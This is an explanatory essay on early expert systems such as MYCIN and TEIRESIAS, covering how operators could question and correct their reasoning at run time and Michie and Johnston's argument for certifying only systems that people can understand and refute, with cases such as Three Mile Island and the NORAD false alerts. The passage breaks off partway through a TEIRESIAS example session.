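# Correcting computer decision systems while they run, and the early case for expert systems that diagnose their own faults

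## Expert systems, run time and what it means to correct a program's reasoning

An expert system is a computer program that gives advice by applying stored human knowledge, usually written as if-then rules, and that can explain its advice. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers and companies built such programs for work normally done by specialists, such as diagnosing infections, judging where a mineral deposit might lie, and choosing components for a customer's computer. Donald Michie, who led machine-intelligence research at Edinburgh and then in Glasgow, treated the ability to explain as part of the definition. In *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, Michie (1985) granted that software that decides well without giving reasons an expert can follow may still have great value, but he classed it with automatic control and operations research instead of calling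 it an expert system.

The best-known example is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University began in the early 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections and the antibiotics to treat them. Many people regard it as the first expert system, according to Shadbolt's *Expert systems* (1989), though DENDRAL, an older Stanford program that worked out the structure of molecules, also has a claim. Shadbolt also reports that four of six landmark systems got no further than a prototype. *Major Lessons from This Work* reports that MYCIN's builders had planned to test it on hospital wards but never did, and that they retired its medical knowledge in 1978. Much of what they wrote about correcting a program in use therefore describes what was possible in a laboratory.

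### Knowledge and procedure

An expert system has two main parts. The knowledge base holds the rules and facts of a subject, such as medicine or geology. The inference engine applies them to a particular case and contains no knowledge of the subject.

An ordinary program mixes knowledge with the procedure that uses it. A programmer who learns that young children should not take tetracycline, because it harms developing bones and teeth, writes a test for age somewhere inside a procedure for choosing drugs. The knowledge then exists only as a step in that procedure, and anyone who wants to find or change it has to read the code. MYCIN kept some knowledge separate, such as its rule warning about tetracycline, but it picked first-choice drugs with a set of procedures in the programming language LISP. Shortliffe admitted in *Details of the Consultation System* that MYCIN could not give a good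 account of how it had picked the drugs, because it produced its explanations by retrieving rules. The team later rewrote those procedures as rules.

*The Creative Computer* (Michie and Johnston, 1984) reproduces an example of such a rule, Rule 047, from a MYCIN consultation. Under this rule, there is weak evidence that a bacterium is *Pseudomonas* if five conditions hold: the bacterium came from the patient's blood, its identity is still uncertain, it is Gram-negative (it does not hold the violet dye of a standard laboratory stain), it is rod-shaped, and the patient has serious burns. The rule gives this conclusion a certainty factor of .4, on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true). The engine uses the certainty of the least certain condition as its confidence in all five, and weakens the conclusion to match. A condition with a certainty of .2 or less counts as unmet.

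A doctor who has never programmed can read Rule 047 and quarrel with it. Someone from a burns unit might think .4 too low.

The Stanford team used this separation in practice when it took the infection rules out of MYCIN and kept the rest as EMYCIN, for "essential MYCIN". Adding about 100 rules on lung disease to EMYCIN produced Puff, which went into routine use at a San Francisco hospital. Michie and Johnston list four advantages of this separation: people can add and change rules easily, the system can explain itself by printing the rules it is acting on, it can check its own rules for consistency, and one knowledge base can serve several purposes. They add that the rule bases of the time were not large, and that nobody knew whether one with 20,000 or 100,000 rules would stay manageable.

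A second limit matters to anyone who hopes to dispute a rule. A MYCIN rule records that one thing is evidence for another, but not what kind of connection they have. *Major Lessons from This Work* concedes that a chance association, a statistical correlation, a cause and a definition all look alike in this format. The tetracycline rule gave the drug and the age limit but didn't mention bones or teeth, so a doctor could read it in full and still not know why it was there.

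### Backward chaining

MYCIN mostly reasons backward. It starts from the question it has to settle and looks for rules that could settle it, a method that programmers call backward chaining. Michie and Johnston illustrate it with seven rules in which each letter stands for a belief:

1. F follows from A and B together.
2. G follows from C and D together.
3. H follows from E alone.
4. J follows from B and G together.
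5. X follows from F and H together.
6. K follows from G and E together.
7. X follows from J and K together.

The beliefs B, C, D and E are known to be true, and the task is to find out whether X is true. Rules 5 and 7 both conclude X. Rule 5 requires F and H. F comes only from rule 1, which requires A and B. A is not known and no rule concludes it, so rule 5 can't be used. Rule 7 requires J and K. J comes from rule 4, which requires B and G. B is known, and G follows from C and D by rule 2. K comes from rule 6, which requires G and E, both now established, so X is true by rule 7.

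The engine never had to work out H, although rule 3 would have given it at once. A system that chained forward from the facts would have derived H along with everything else. The wasted work is trivial with seven rules, but MYCIN grew to about 500, and forward chaining there could have made a doctor answer questions that had no bearing on the patient.

In a real consultation, the system would ask the user about the missing A. Van Melle explains in *The Structure of the MYCIN System* that MYCIN asks the user for any information its rules cannot supply, and ignores the rule that needs it if the user cannot answer. In the consultation that Michie and Johnston print, MYCIN is trying to identify a bacterium, and Rule 047 depends on whether the patient has burns. Only the doctor can supply that fact, so MYCIN asks for it in question 23. The doctor answers no, so the rule does not apply. Whereas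 the engine in the lettered example can stop at the first rule that succeeds, most of MYCIN's rules offer evidence short of proof, so it tries all the rules that bear on a question and combines their support, unless it can establish the answer with certainty.

The stored record of these steps is called the trace, and a person can use it to find the error when the conclusion is wrong. If somebody entered D by mistake, G loses its support, and so do J and K, which depend on G, and X, which depends on them. If D is correct but rule 2 is wrong, because C and D do not in fact imply G, the same conclusions lose their support. But the bad rule will also produce G in every future case where C and D hold, however carefully people enter the facts.

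### Design time, run time and conceptual bugs

Design time is when people write and test a program, and run time is when it works on a real case. In expert systems, the two periods also involve different people. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes the model at Stanford, in which engineers help experts build a system that others later use for advice. MYCIN's builders expected no overlap between the people who build a system and those who routinely use it. The operator, the person in charge of the system while it is in use, is therefore usually someone who did not write it.

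Builders find many faults at design time. *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine* describes how EMYCIN helped them debug a new knowledge base on sample cases. The faults that remain when the program is in use are of two kinds. A coding slip is a mistake in the instructions. For example, a program that measures elapsed time goes wrong at midnight because the programmer forgot that the clock returns to zero. A conceptual bug is an error in what the program treats as true or relevant, and it can lead to bad advice even when the code is correct.

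A pilot system that Edinburgh researchers built for British Petroleum, to trace faults on North Sea oil platforms, shows how easily a conceptual bug can get into a program. A lit indicator suggests that a certain relief valve has lifted, but the indicator may be faulty, and the rules had to allow for that. Michie and Johnston report that experts in such sessions would remark, well into the work, that they never trusted certain gauges, which no operating manual mentioned. If nobody had said so, the program would have treated those gauges as fully reliable, and no inspection of the code would have revealed the error.

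John McDermott designed R1, a system that configured computers for Digital Equipment Corporation. He worried that some of R1's supporters at the company regarded it as a program that could be finished and freed of bugs. He thought they should have regarded it as an expert, who will always make some errors of judgement.

Michie described how run-time "bugs", by which he meant conceptual ones, were fixed in practice. Customers complain, their complaints reach the development laboratory, and eventually a knowledge engineer (the specialist who turns an expert's knowledge into rules) works with an expert to remove the fault. The bug therefore appears at run time but is only repaired by returning to design time. Waiting for that repair may be acceptable with a program that forecasts share prices, but it is little help to an engineer on a platform that has just shut down.

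### Five powers an operator may have

How much an operator can do about a conceptual bug on the spot depends on the system. Consider a heating controller in an ordinary house. One of its rules is that if nothing has moved in the hall for two hours, the house is empty. Others follow from that: if the house is empty, turn off the heating, turn off the hot water and set the burglar alarm. One day somebody is ill in bed upstairs. The hall is still, and the house goes cold. From weakest to strongest, the powers that the householder might have are these:

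1. Stop the system. The householder switches the controller off at the wall. It does no more harm, and no more good either: somebody now has to run the boiler by hand.
2. Overrule its output. The householder turns the heating back on and leaves the controller running. The bedroom warms up, but the controller still takes the house to be empty, so the water stays cold and the alarm is still set.
3. See its reasoning. A display shows the chain from the still hall to the empty house to the cold radiators. The householder now knows which step is wrong and has no means of changing it.
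4. Make a case correction. The householder enters that the house is occupied today. The controller reworks everything that depended on the false belief, and the heating, the water and the alarm all come right together. Tomorrow the old rule applies again.
5. Make a rule correction. The householder changes the rule, so that a still hall counts as an empty house only if the front door has opened since the last movement indoors. This alters today's conclusion and every later one.

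Run-time debuggability means the last two powers, an operator's ability to find and to correct a fault in the system's reasoning while the system is in use. The phrase is a convenient description, not an established term of the period. An operator usually finds the fault by seeing the reasoning, but this does not correct it. Overruling the system corrects only that one result. At the San Francisco hospital, doctors checked every report that Puff produced and signed 85 per cent of them unchanged. Amending one of the others corrected that report but did not change any of Puff's hundred or so rules.

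MYCIN allowed both kinds of correction, but by different people. A doctor could type CHANGE and the number of a question, then give a new answer, and the program would rework the case without asking again for the answers that were right. The doctor could change only these answers and could not directly delete an inference. Medical experts changed the rules, usually with a programmer who translated their English into LISP.

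A new rule can have effects that its author did not foresee. In the heating example, the householder's new rule fails as soon as the last person leaves by the back door, and the controller then heats an empty house all day. Shortliffe warned that a single new rule in MYCIN could open an entirely new chain of reasoning. His safeguard was a library of stored patient cases, on which the team could run the altered program and look for unintended changes in its advice. An operator with a case in progress has little time for this check, so the strongest of the five powers is also the easiest to misuse.

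Software that people trust with important decisions raises two questions. The first is whether certification, an authority's formal approval to use a system for a given purpose, should depend on operators having these powers. Michie and Johnston leaned towards yes. They wanted programs to work within what Michie called the human window, the range of memory use and calculation that people can follow, and they wanted people to be able to refute the programs' decisions as well as inspect them. The second question is whether a program can do part of the fault-finding itself, by detecting and locating errors in its own knowledge, reasoning or components, so that the operator does not have to notice every error unaided.

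## The argument for certifying only systems whose operators can understand and refute them

Michie and Johnston built their case for certification on accidents and near-accidents in control rooms, none of which contained an expert system. They meant it to cover any computing system on which many people depend. They spread the reasoning over a chapter without numbering its steps, but it comes to this:

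1. People are handing computers work on which lives or the economy depend, such as air traffic control, air defence and the running of nuclear power stations.
2. Any such system will sometimes go wrong, or appear to, and a person will then have to decide whether to step in.
3. People can step in usefully only if they understand, in the time they have, what the system is doing and why.
4. People can understand a system only if it stores knowledge and reasons on a human scale, in concepts they already have.
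5. Designers who aim only to get the most out of the machine will produce systems that people cannot understand.
6. An understandable system will perform less well than the best opaque one, but the loss is worth accepting.

Michie and Johnston conclude that a socially responsible designer must make a system's decisions "not only scrutable but refutable". At the end of the chapter, they write that a system on which many people depend may one day be refused a certificate because nobody can follow its strategies. They compare this to the inspection of cars, which authorities already check for roadworthiness and, more recently, for excessive noise and poisonous fumes.

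Michie had used the image of pollution before. *The Importance of Explainability* (Ireson-Paine, 2024) quotes a 1982 paper in which he warned against control rooms "polluted with uncomprehended descriptions" that their own computers had generated. The comparison with exhaust fumes also suggests why a forecast might become a demand. If economic pressure pushes builders towards opaque systems, they are unlikely to stop building them until somebody outside the industry makes them.

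Michie and Johnston accept opaque systems for tasks of low or moderate complexity. A program that schedules work better than a project manager can remain a black box as long as the manager likes the schedules. They want operators to be able to understand the system where a problem is so hard that people and machines must work on it together, and where lives or the management of the economy are at stake.

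### Three Mile Island and the Hoogovens steel mill

On 28 March 1979 a fault cut off part of the cooling water at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The incident should have been minor, but it severely damaged the reactor core. According to Michie and Johnston, between 100 and 200 alarms went off in the first few minutes. They quote a government inspector who admitted that he had been quite unable to follow what was going on.

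The official inquiry supports the lower figure. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which reported in October 1979, counted over 100 alarms in the early stages and found that the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. The engineering firm that designed the plant had recognised this danger during that work but never resolved it.

Michie and Johnston mention that a relief valve stuck open, but not the indicator light that misled the operators. The valve opened correctly when the pressure rose, then failed to close when the pressure fell. According to the President's Commission, the light showed only that the controls had sent the signal to close the valve. The operators thought it meant that the valve was shut, and the reactor kept losing coolant for more than two hours. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators cut the flow from 1,000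 gallons a minute to less than 100. They had been trained to keep the water in one vessel at a set level, and they feared that the system was filling up completely. The Commission concluded that if they had left the pumps alone, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open.

The Three Mile Island accident is good evidence that people who misunderstand a system intervene badly. It is weaker evidence that programs should explain themselves, because no program there had reached a conclusion that the operators needed to dispute. A sensor on the valve would have helped them more than a program that explained its reasoning. The President's Commission also blamed poor training, inadequate written procedures, and a manufacturer and a regulator that had failed to pass on warnings. At the Davis-Besse plant in September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open and operators had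 interfered with the emergency cooling in the same way. That reactor was running at only 9 per cent power and was not seriously damaged.

The steel mill is closer to what Michie and Johnston had in mind, because its operators did face decisions made by a computer. In 1975 the Dutch company Estel Hoogovens opened a highly automated mill at IJmuiden for rolling hot steel into strip. Managers expected productivity to rise, but it fell. Consultants from the British Steel Corporation blamed the link between operator and machine. The operators did not fully understand the control theory behind the computer's programs, so they stood back and sometimes left their control positions empty. They stepped in only when something was plainly going wrong, and the delay reduced the mill's output below that of plants using older methods.

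The existing displays showed only the state of the process. The consultants recommended displays that would help operators understand the automation's decisions. Michie and Johnston, who took the story from a 1977 article in *New Scientist*, give no production figures and do not report whether better displays raised output. The new design had also enclosed the path of the strip, so the operators could no longer see the steel they were rolling, which may explain some of their withdrawal.

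### The false missile alerts of 1979–80

Michie and Johnston's third case is a run of false warnings from the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), whose computers in Colorado alerted American commanders to incoming missiles. They count three in eight months. An operator caused the first by loading a tape meant for an exercise, the failure of a single integrated circuit caused the second, and an attempt to reproduce the second caused the third.

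Official records confirm the outline, although the first alert was harder to explain than a wrong tape. The General Accounting Office (GAO) found in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that test data had accidentally entered the live system on 9 November 1979. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, software that simulated a Soviet attack had somehow reached the regular warning display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure. President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was telephoned in the night with a report of 250 missiles, and then again with a report of 2,200. He was about a minute from ringing the President when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive also documents a minor false alert on 28 May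 1980, previously unknown to the public.

Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, reconstructed the second alert for the Senate. At about 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles on the way. A display at the Pentagon showed a different set of missiles.

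The cause was a faulty circuit in the equipment that put NORAD's finished results into messages. To check that its lines were working, NORAD continually sent messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The circuit replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random.

Within minutes every command post had decided that the warning was false. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons: the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a plausible attack, and the command posts were seeing different things. Strategic Air Command could check the satellites and radars because some of them sent it data directly as well as through NORAD.

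Michie and Johnston want an officer who receives such a warning to be able to ask the system why it issued it. The officers on 3 June refuted the warning without such an explanation. The computer that analysed the sensor data had made no mistake, and the officers identified the message as false from evidence that had not passed through the faulty circuit. Operators with a second source of information can therefore refute a system even if it explains nothing. The case does support the demand for visibility in one respect, since NORAD's own staff could not see what they were transmitting until they later added a display.

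Accounts differ on how dangerous the alerts were. Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had been close to nuclear war in June 1980 and credited the people in the system with judging the data correctly. GAO wrote that the false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument the National Security Archive summarises, distrusted official confidence in human safeguards because officers might have reacted differently if the false warning had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. Hart and Goldwater also worried that staff who were good at dismissing stray data might not have coped with a real attack that began with such data.

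### Thompson's chess table

Michie and Johnston took their example of a program that nobody could question from chess. At a computing congress in Toronto in 1977, Ken Thompson of Bell Telephone Laboratories showed a program that played the ending of King and Rook against King and Queen. With best play, the side with the Queen wins from all but a few special positions. Two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, took the Queen against the program. They tried many times and could not win, although every position they faced was winning.

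Thompson had no complete set of rules for this ending. Instead, he had the computer work out the right move in each of about four million positions and store the results in a table. The calculation runs backwards, by a method that programmers call retrograde analysis:

1. Mark every position in which the side with the Queen has already won.
2. Mark every position from which that side can move into a marked one.
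3. Mark every position in which all the defender's moves lead into marked ones.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until there is nothing left to mark, and record how many moves each position is from defeat.

To defend, the program looks up the position and plays the move that puts off defeat for longest.

Chess players learn never to separate the King from the Rook in this ending, because the Rook needs the King's protection. The program separated them repeatedly. Berliner and Day wanted to know its strategy, but they could not learn it from Thompson or the program, because the program took every move from a table that did not represent goals, threats or plans.

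Michie and Johnston then imagine two supervisors of a system built in the same way to run a transport network or an air defence. One day it does the equivalent of separating its King and Rook. The supervisors ask each other whether it has broken down, then ask the system, which repeats its answer. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates makes the same complaint about writing, which only repeats itself when you ask what it means.

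The table was right, which weakens the example. A master with the power to overrule it would have brought the King and Rook back together and lost sooner. The episode shows that experts may be unable to judge an opaque system, but not that the system is likely to err. Still, the supervisors' difficulty is real. Thompson could calculate every position in a small ending, but nobody can do that for a continent's traffic, so the supervisors could not assume that a strange decision was a brilliant one.

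### The human window

Thompson's table needed a large memory and almost no calculation. Other chess programs store little and choose a move by calculating what could follow from each possible one. Someone who asks why such a program chose a move can get a list of everything it calculated, which might cover a million positions or a hundred million.

Nobody could read through a hundred million positions. Michie and Johnston estimate that a person doing intellectual work can make about 18 mental discriminations a second and hold about seven items in short-term memory, give or take perhaps 50 per cent. At that rate, spending one discrimination on each position would take more than 15 hours for a million positions and over two months without sleep for a hundred million. They see the same problem in the alarms and print-outs at Three Mile Island, which gave the operators too much information and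 led them to make more mistakes.

A look-up table therefore gives a questioner too little, and a deep search gives too much. The human window lies between them, where a program uses about as much memory and calculation as a person could. A system's place on this scale is separate from how well it performs. Thompson's table played superbly, but a table full of bad moves would have been just as hard to question.

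A program must represent the problem in concepts that its users recognise, as well as use the right amount of memory and calculation. A chess player, for example, wants to hear that White must drive the enemy King to the edge of the board. Michie and Johnston doubted that builders could achieve this by adding a friendly screen, or a routine that prints each step, to a program designed without regard for its readers. They compared this to giving people in Dover powerful telescopes to see the Eiffel Tower, which would be hidden by the curve of the earth however good the telescope. They regarded rule-based expert systems as a start, since their builders take the concepts from human specialists, but thought that much research remained. They also proposed that factory robots should signal to each other in synthetic speech, so that supervisors could listen. Work at Edinburgh had shown that this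 was feasible.

Whether a system is understandable depends on who operates it, which makes this an awkward test for certification. MYCIN's rule about burns and *Pseudomonas* makes sense to a doctor, but most patients would understand little of it. Time matters too, since an explanation that takes an afternoon to study would be useless to an officer who has minutes to judge a missile warning. An authority would therefore have to approve a system for operators with a stated level of training and amount of time, and could not call it understandable in general.

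### Certifying a program that is never finished

McDermott warned that R1, his computer-configuring program, would always make some mistakes, which raises another difficulty for certification. In a passage that Michie and Johnston quote, he said that a finished program has no bugs, by definition, and added, "When experts are finished, on the other hand, they're dead." He argued that a knowledge-based program needed a fairly long apprenticeship, and wondered whether Digital Equipment Corporation, or any large company, was emotionally prepared to give real responsibility to a program it knew would sometimes be wrong.

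Fallibility alone need not prevent a program from being certified. Authorities license doctors and pilots as competent even though they make mistakes. An authority could certify a program in the same way, by setting limits on the rate and severity of its errors and testing whether it stays within them.

Constant change is harder to deal with. Michie and Johnston doubted that an expert system would ever be finished, because its experts' knowledge keeps growing. If an authority certifies a system in January and an operator changes one of its rules during an emergency in March, the system in charge is no longer the one the authority approved. Requiring approval before every change would keep the certificate valid, but operators could no longer correct a rule on the spot.

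Case corrections cause less trouble because they don't change the rules. An authority could therefore approve a fixed set of rules and a facility for correcting individual cases, and require any new rule to pass a set of stored test cases, like the MYCIN team's, before it takes effect. It could also put an expiry date on the certificate. Michie and Johnston's comparison with a car's roadworthiness test supports this, since a car that passes must later be tested again.

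A certifier can honestly say that a particular version of a program like R1 is competent for a particular time, but not that the program is finished.

### From refuting a decision to correcting the reasoning

Michie and Johnston do not define "refutable", and the word covers less than run-time debuggability. Refuting a decision shows that it is wrong but does not change the reasoning behind it. On 3 June 1980 officers showed that the first missiles on the display were false, and more appeared. This did not fix the circuit, which engineers had to track down later. Refutation was still enough, because the officers could disregard NORAD's messages and rely on the sensors. Overruling a computer can also be enough. Michie and Johnston credit the return of the damaged Apollo 13 spacecraft to people who overrode its computer, and to the designers who had made that possible.

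To show that operators also need to correct a system's reasoning, the argument needs the further premise that operators will meet faults they cannot safely ignore, work around or leave for the designers, and that they are more likely to fix these faults than to make matters worse.

The first half of the argument is plausible. A single false belief can affect many decisions, as the heating controller's did, and an operator who overrules those decisions one at a time may miss one. A system running a power station or guiding aircraft may also need correcting long before a knowledge engineer can get to it.

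The second requirement, that operators be able to refute the system, is much harder to justify. The operators at Three Mile Island believed that an open valve was shut, and so they throttled emergency pumps that were working correctly. Michie and Johnston could fairly reply that these operators had not understood the system, which is why they wanted to require understanding. But then the power to correct a system is useful only when the operator already understands what is wrong, and dangerous otherwise. Expertise is no guarantee either, since Berliner and Day understood chess very well and would have "corrected" some of the best moves in Thompson's table.

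The premise needs evidence that people who can see a program's reasoning make better corrections than people who cannot. Michie and Johnston offer cases of confusion but no experiment comparing the two groups. Their cases are a stronger argument for showing operators a system's true state and giving them an independent way to check it than for letting them change its rules.

### Efficiency, and decisions that computers should not make

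The opposing view is that efficiency should decide how a program works. Michie and Johnston call this "technomorphic" and fairly present its argument that brains and computers have different strengths, so the best method for one is unlikely to be the best for the other. On this view, a programmer has no reason to give a machine human limits just because a leading chess player cannot look ahead through a million positions or a meteorologist cannot solve differential equations in his head.

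Michie and Johnston accept this where the aim is to get the most out of the machine, but they argue that the machine's efficiency is not the only thing that matters. They say that performance must be sacrificed for transparency, and they think this is acceptable because machines, unlike people, keep getting cheaper.

That answer works if the sacrifice is in speed or memory, which a cheaper or larger computer can make up, but not if it is in accuracy. Suppose an opaque program misses one serious illness in a hundred and a transparent one misses two. Cheaper computers would not prevent the extra missed diagnosis, and an authority that refused to certify the opaque program would have to justify accepting it.

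Two medical examples in the same book soften the conflict. In a trial on ten difficult cases of infection, meningitis experts judged prescriptions by MYCIN and nine doctors without knowing the source of each, and MYCIN scored highest. A transparent program could therefore do at least as well as the people it advised, although the trial was small and included no opaque program. The other example is a program that diagnosed acute abdominal pain but could not explain its diagnoses. Michie and Johnston report that doctors kept using it only because their superiors pressed them to. An accurate program does not help patients if doctors ignore it. But this argument is about trust, and it would not hold wherever people came to rely on opaque systems willingly.

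Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the opposite objection. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers should not be given tasks that call for wisdom and an understanding of human life, even if they could perform them. Michie and Johnston found the book eloquent and moving about excessive faith in technology, but wrong about artificial intelligence. They said so in a note on further reading and gave no argument for it.

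Michie and Weizenbaum debated each other on British television in 1984. Tebbutt (1984) thought neither had used the time well, and set out Weizenbaum's case himself in *Good Data Going Bad*. Weizenbaum feared, as Michie did, that computer systems were outgrowing human comprehension. He also feared that they would make decisions about people without any human values. One of his examples came from the Vietnam War. When American aircraft bombed targets in Cambodia, a local computer replaced the forbidden map coordinates with permitted ones in Vietnam before sending the details to the Pentagon. The Pentagon's summaries then seemed to prove that the Cambodian raids had not taken place, and people believed them because they came from a computer.

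Those summaries would have passed a readability test, since anyone at the Pentagon could have understood them. But nobody could have refuted them without evidence from outside the system, such as a pilot's account.

The Cambodian reports were false, and a better system might have exposed them. Weizenbaum's main objection would apply even to an honest and accurate system. A program might recommend prison sentences and list its rules in plain English, so that a judge could inspect, dispute and change every one. It would meet all of Michie and Johnston's conditions, but Weizenbaum could still object that computers should have no part in sentencing people. Michie and Johnston do not answer this objection, because they start from the observation that people are handing such work to computers and never ask which work people should keep. Tebbutt sympathised with Weizenbaum but thought that systems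 able to explain their reasoning might still improve on existing ones, if they were given the time to do it.

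## How an operator questions a running program and corrects it

Shortliffe added MYCIN's first explanation command, RULE, as a tool for the system's programmers. It displayed the rule behind MYCIN's current question in the programming language LISP. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the team's own history of this work, reports that people at the weekly research meetings then realized that showing the rule in English would give a doctor at least part of the reason for the question. Randall Davis, who wrote his thesis on the subject, later turned RULE into WHY and added a second command, HOW.

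The team also took up an argument published in 1973 by Gorry, who was working on a kidney disease program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He wanted a program to identify the steps and facts in each deduction so that an expert could correct any that were wrong. His argument linked explanation to correction early on, though he had in mind the experts who improve a system rather than everyone who consults it.

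### WHY and HOW

*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) includes a consultation in which MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine which broad group the bacterium belongs to. It lists what it has already established: the bacterium is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, Rule 037 will give strong evidence (.8) that the bacterium is one of the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*.

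When the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN explains that it needs the category to determine the bacterium's identity, and prints Rule 003, which connects the two. Each further WHY moves the explanation one step closer to the question the consultation is meant to answer.

The HOW command traces the reasoning in the opposite direction. The doctor types HOW and the number of the statement about oxygen, and MYCIN shows that Rule 027 supported it with a certainty of .8. The doctor then does the same for the Gram stain, and MYCIN shows that he supplied that fact himself in answer to question 11.

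That last reply helps someone looking for an error because it shows where the program's reasoning relies on an answer a person typed. A doctor who realises he misread the stain can correct that answer with MYCIN's CHANGE command. If he is sure of the stain, he has to look for the fault in one of the rules.

HOW can also show rules that MYCIN has not yet tried. In a draft chapter called *Explanation* (1980), Davis shows a reply that lists one rule MYCIN has already used to decide which bacteria to treat, one it is using now and one it will try later.

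A long chain of reasoning would need a tedious number of WHYs, so Davis let users choose the size of the step. WHY 4 covered four-tenths of the distance to the top in a single reply. He measured the distance each rule added as the negative logarithm of its certainty factor. A rule with a factor of 1, which is often just a definition, added no distance, and a less certain rule added more. Davis admitted that the measure had no formal justification and did not account for what the user already knew. A user who found the summary too brief could type EXPLAIN to get the missing steps.

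### What the program stores

WHY and HOW depend on MYCIN's trace, which the team called the history tree. Each point in the tree is a goal, such as identifying the bacterium. For each goal, MYCIN records whether it asked the user or tried rules, whether each rule succeeded, and why any rule failed. When a rule needs a fact that MYCIN lacks, finding that fact becomes a new goal on a branch below.

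In the example, the goal of finding the category is below the goal of finding the identity and above the question about the hospital. MYCIN answers the first WHY with the goal directly above the question and the rule that links them. It answers HOW by looking at the branches below.

MYCIN must also be able to read its own rules, to print them in English and to separate the conditions it has established from those it has not. To make this possible, the team wrote every rule using a set of only about 60 basic functions. Each function has a template that shows where its arguments go. The template for CONCLUDE has places for the object, the attribute, its value and the strength of the conclusion. To find every rule that can identify *Neisseria*, a routine searches the rules about identity for that name in the place for the value. A new rule needs no explanatory text of its own, as long as its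 author uses the same functions.

MYCIN had no such description of its inference engine. Its programmers built their knowledge of how the engine worked into the explanation routines, so almost any change to the engine meant rewriting those routines. Davis thought nobody could yet add explanations like these to a finished system, because designers had to plan for them from the start. If an authority had required explanations for certification, the owners of most existing programs would therefore have had to build new ones.

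Davis also decided that the explanations must be accurate even where this made them harder to understand, and he did not tidy up MYCIN's less impressive behaviour. An accurate explanation could still puzzle its reader, because the builders had ordered the conditions of some rules just to make MYCIN pursue one matter before another, and nothing in the system marked those rules. WHY could also answer only one kind of question, so a doctor could not find out why MYCIN had asked about the hospital at that point, or why it had asked about that instead of something else.

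*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* cites a survey in which 200 physicians ranked good explanations as the most important requirement for a program that advised them. The same history lists both persuasion and debugging among the purposes of explanation. These two purposes conflict when the program is wrong, because a doctor persuaded by the explanation will not look for the bug.

### Withdrawing a faulty indicator

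The Edinburgh oil-platform system illustrates numerically what a case correction does. Michie and Johnston reproduce a few of its rules in AL/X, the language its builders wrote them in. The system prompts an engineer to rate an observation from +5 (certainly true) to −5 (certainly false), where 0 means he has no idea.

One set of rules concerns the belief that a relief valve has lifted to let out excess pressure. Before any evidence comes in, the system gives this a probability of .005. Three observations can change that probability, and each has two factors. The system multiplies the odds that the valve has lifted by one factor if the observation is certainly true, and by the other if it is certainly false.

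| Observation | Factor if true | Factor if false |
|---|---|---|
| The valve's indicator is on | 800 | .001 |
| The pressure reached the level at which the valve lifts | 400 | .005 |
| There is noise or cooling near the valve | 200 | .5 |

A probability of .005 is the same as odds of 1 to 199. Suppose the engineer sees that the indicator is on and answers +5:

1. The system multiplies the odds by 800, which makes them 800 to 199, or about 4 to 1.
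2. Odds of 4 to 1 are a probability of 0.80, so the system now thinks that the valve has probably lifted.
3. The engineer remembers that this indicator is faulty. He withdraws his answer by changing it to 0.
4. The system no longer multiplies by anything, and the probability returns to .005.

Once the engineer has excluded the indicator, the system judges the valve from the remaining evidence. If he can hear gas rushing near the valve, the factor of 200 raises the probability from 0.005 to about 0.50. Had he left the indicator in, the same noise would have made the system almost certain. The correction also affects other conclusions, because the system uses the valve's state as evidence about other faults, such as a valve that lifts at too low a pressure. If the engineer had only ignored the 0.80, he might still have followed the system's advice to suspect the valve.

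The operator could also make the correction badly. If he answers −5 to express his distrust of the indicator, the system multiplies the odds by .001 and the probability falls to about one in 200,000. It would then treat a broken lamp as excellent evidence that the valve had stayed shut. A light misled the operators at Three Mile Island in much the same way.

The wording of the question makes this mistake easier to make. The question is how certain the engineer is that the indicator is on. It is on, so the literal answer is +5, but to get the right result he has to claim that he has no idea. He disputes only the link between the lamp and the valve. The builders partly anticipated this, since their network includes the possibility that the valve's switch has shorted. But an operator who already knows about a fault needs a way to tell the system directly, without giving a false answer to a different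 question.

The printed rules also contain an error that no case correction can fix. They give the indicator a .01 probability of being on before anyone looks at it. In 10,000 shutdowns, the indicator should be on in 100, and the valve should have lifted in 50. Even if the indicator comes on every time the valve lifts, the valve will have lifted in only 50 of the 100 shutdowns when the indicator is on. The probability that the valve has lifted when the indicator is on should therefore be no higher than 0.50, but the factor of 800 makes it 0.80.

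At least one of the numbers must be wrong. Reducing the .01 to about .006 would make the figures agree and leave the answer at 0.80. Reducing the 800 to about 200 would also make them agree, but would change the answer to 0.50. Anyone can find the contradiction by checking the printed rules by hand, but choosing the right repair requires knowing how often the lamp comes on, and the rules do not show where any of the numbers came from.

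### Repairing a rule with TEIRESIAS

Davis built TEIRESIAS, a program that worked alongside MYCIN and let a medical expert change MYCIN's rules without writing LISP. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) includes a complete session. Davis played the expert himself and staged the fault by deleting a rule, so that one example would show most of the program's abilities.

The patient has bacteria in his blood, and MYCIN concludes that they are probably *E. coli* or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert accepts *E. coli* but says that *Pseudomonas* should not be on the list and that MYCIN has missed *Klebsiella* and a type of *Proteus*. TEIRESIAS lets him find the fault himself, be guided to it or leave it for another time. He chooses to be guided.

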